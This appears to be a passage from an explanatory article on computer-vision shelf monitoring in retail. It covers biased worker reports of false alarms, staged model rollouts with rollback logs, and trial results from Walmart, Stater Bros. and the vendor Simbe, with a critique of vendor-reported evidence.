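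Workers can also report false alarms if their app has a "nothing wrong here" button. These reports are easy to collect but biased. A tired worker may press the button without walking to the shelf. A worker whose manager tracks completed tasks may mark a false alarm as "done". Someone who arrives an hour late may report a real gap as a false alarm because a colleague has already filled it.

If an audit finds that 28% of alarms are false but workers report only 14% as false, workers are probably reporting about half of the false alarms. If their reports later fall to 7%, either the model has improved or workers are reporting fewer of the false alarms, and only another audit can show which. Retraining the model on unchecked reports is risky because, if workers often dismiss alarms for a top shelf that is hard to reach, the model may learn to ignore gaps there.

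### Updating thousands of devices

A new version of the model needs its own test, even if it scores better on the developer's images. The cheapest method is to run the old and new versions on the same live pictures and check only the shelf positions where they disagree. They might disagree on 200 of 20,000 positions. If employees check a random 100 of those and the new version is right on 65, it is very probably more accurate. A retailer should still count extra false alarms and extra misses separately, because they have different costs. This method doesn't reveal mistakes that both versions make, but those don't affect the choice between them.

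The update can then go to five stores, then 50, then 500. The first five should include stores with the oldest computers and the most difficult lighting, since an update that works only in the newest stores will fail in more places later. The wait between groups depends on how long a mistake takes to appear. Unneeded soup that keeps for five days becomes waste only after those five days, so a one-day trial would miss it.

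If a new yoghurt lid makes the model detect false gaps in 500 stores, the retailer can stop the bad orders at once by marking that yoghurt's shelves as "unknown" everywhere, then release the retrained model in stages. This is safer than skipping the steps above, which a retailer may be tempted to do when a correction is urgent.

Each device should keep the previous model so that it can switch back without a large download. The confidence thresholds and product pictures have to switch back with the model. An old model running with thresholds chosen for a new one may order soup when the true probability that soup is needed is well below 80%.

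Going back to the old version doesn't undo what the new one did. To find and reverse its actions, the retailer needs a log that links each action to:

- the device and the time of the picture
- the versions of the model, thresholds and product pictures
- the reading and its confidence score
- the stock record before and after any change
- the order number, and the name of anyone who approved it

Suppose a faulty version sets 1,000 records to zero in the first five stores. With the log, the retailer can list all 1,000 and cancel the orders that followed. If the faulty version lowered a record by 20, the software should add 20 to the current figure rather than restore the old one, because sales and deliveries have continued. If someone has counted the product since the error, the software should leave the figure alone.

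### Trials that ended or expanded

The best-known decision to stop came in 2020, when Walmart ended its contract with Bossa Nova Robotics for shelf-scanning robots. Fortune's *Walmart Is Putting Shelf-Scanning Robots in Over 50 U.S. Stores* (2017) describes robots with camera towers that looked for missing products and wrong prices, and passed the results to employees, who restocked the shelves. By 2020 the robots were in about 500 stores, and Walmart had planned to expand to 1,000. A spokesperson told Retail Dive that the company was "trying other ideas".

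*Walmart Unplugs Its Fleet of Shelf-Scanning Robots* (Das, 2020) summarises The Wall Street Journal's report on why Walmart stopped using the robots. Walmart had found other, often simpler methods that worked just as well. More online orders meant more employees in the aisles, who could notice missing products themselves. The head of Walmart's American business was also concerned about how customers would react to the robots. Bossa Nova's chief executive told Fierce Electronics that its technology had excelled in Walmart's stores, but he didn't comment on Walmart's decision.

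Both could be right, because an accurate robot may add little to what employees already notice. Suppose the robot finds 990 of 1,000 gaps. If employees would have noticed 300 of the 1,000 anyway, it adds about 690. If employees collecting online orders notice 900, it adds at most 100, even though its accuracy is the same. A trial therefore has to compare the system with the best cheap alternative, and repeat the comparison when the way people work changes. Walmart's Canadian business began testing fixed shelf cameras in the same year, so the company had not given up on shelf images.

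Other retailers expanded after their pilots but published less about the results. Retail TouchPoints' *Stater Bros. Deploys AI Produce Ordering to Improve Inventory Management* (2025) reports that the California chain extended an ordering program from Afresh to the produce departments of all 169 stores. Sales improved and waste fell in the pilot, but the report gives no figures.

An earlier case study by the Pacific Coast Collaborative (2022), a partnership of governments on North America's west coast, covers two retailers that used AI to reduce food waste. It measured the right outcomes, namely waste, sales, profit margins and labour. Benefits were measurable after eight weeks, labour efficiency rose by up to 20% per store, and both retailers went on to expand. The study also lists seasonality as a challenge, so eight-week results need careful interpretation.

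The most detailed recent example of a staged trial comes from a vendor, Simbe. Its *How a Leading U.S. Grocer Improved On-Shelf Availability and Unlocked $200K* describes an unnamed chain that first compared several technologies in four stores. Simbe reports 98% precision for its robot, 85% for mobile devices and 80% for fixed cameras. It doesn't report recall, so the comparison doesn't show how many shelf gaps each technology missed.

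The grocer then tested the robots in 35 more stores against a control group. Simbe reports extra sales of more than $200,000 per store a year and 35% fewer gaps that staff could control. Most of those gaps remained or reopened, even though store teams marked 99% of their daily task lists as done. The project team expected to recommend a chainwide rollout to the company's leaders by the end of 2026.

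For a store that sells $40 million a year, $200,000 is 0.5% of sales. With the variation between stores assumed earlier, 35 stores in each group would give a margin of error of almost two percentage points. Simbe describes the gains as statistically significant. That could be true if the stores were more alike than assumed or the analysis used sales of individual products, but Simbe doesn't explain the calculation in its account.

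The controlled tests of shelf robots described here come from the company that sells them, while the independent tests examined other methods:

| Reported by | What the test changed | Stores with and without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Simbe, a vendor | Robots that create restocking tasks | 8 and 8 |
| Simbe, a vendor | Robots that create restocking tasks | 35 and a control group |
| Li and colleagues | Ordering recommendations without cameras | Some stores of one chain and the rest |
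| Rekik and colleagues | A full count by hand | 1 and 1 |
| *RFID Enabled Visibility and Retail Inventory Record Inaccuracy* | Radio tags on cartons | 31 and 31 |

Independent results are often less favorable than vendors' own. In the convenience stores that Li and colleagues studied, the ordering program made products more reliably available. They report that it did not hurt sales, but they do not report that it raised them. A vendor that measured only availability could have presented the same result as a clear commercial success.

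Vendors also take part in research on how much store inefficiency costs. AI News' *Computer vision deployments drive retail productivity gains* (2026) cites a study by Coresight Research, in partnership with Simbe and the software company RELEX, that puts the cost at 6.4% of gross sales. Even if that estimate is right, it doesn't show how much of the loss a camera can recover.

A retailer can make its own trial much more trustworthy without hiring university researchers. It can choose the stores at random instead of letting the vendor pick them, set the measures and end date in advance, and have its own finance staff calculate the result from checkout and waste records.
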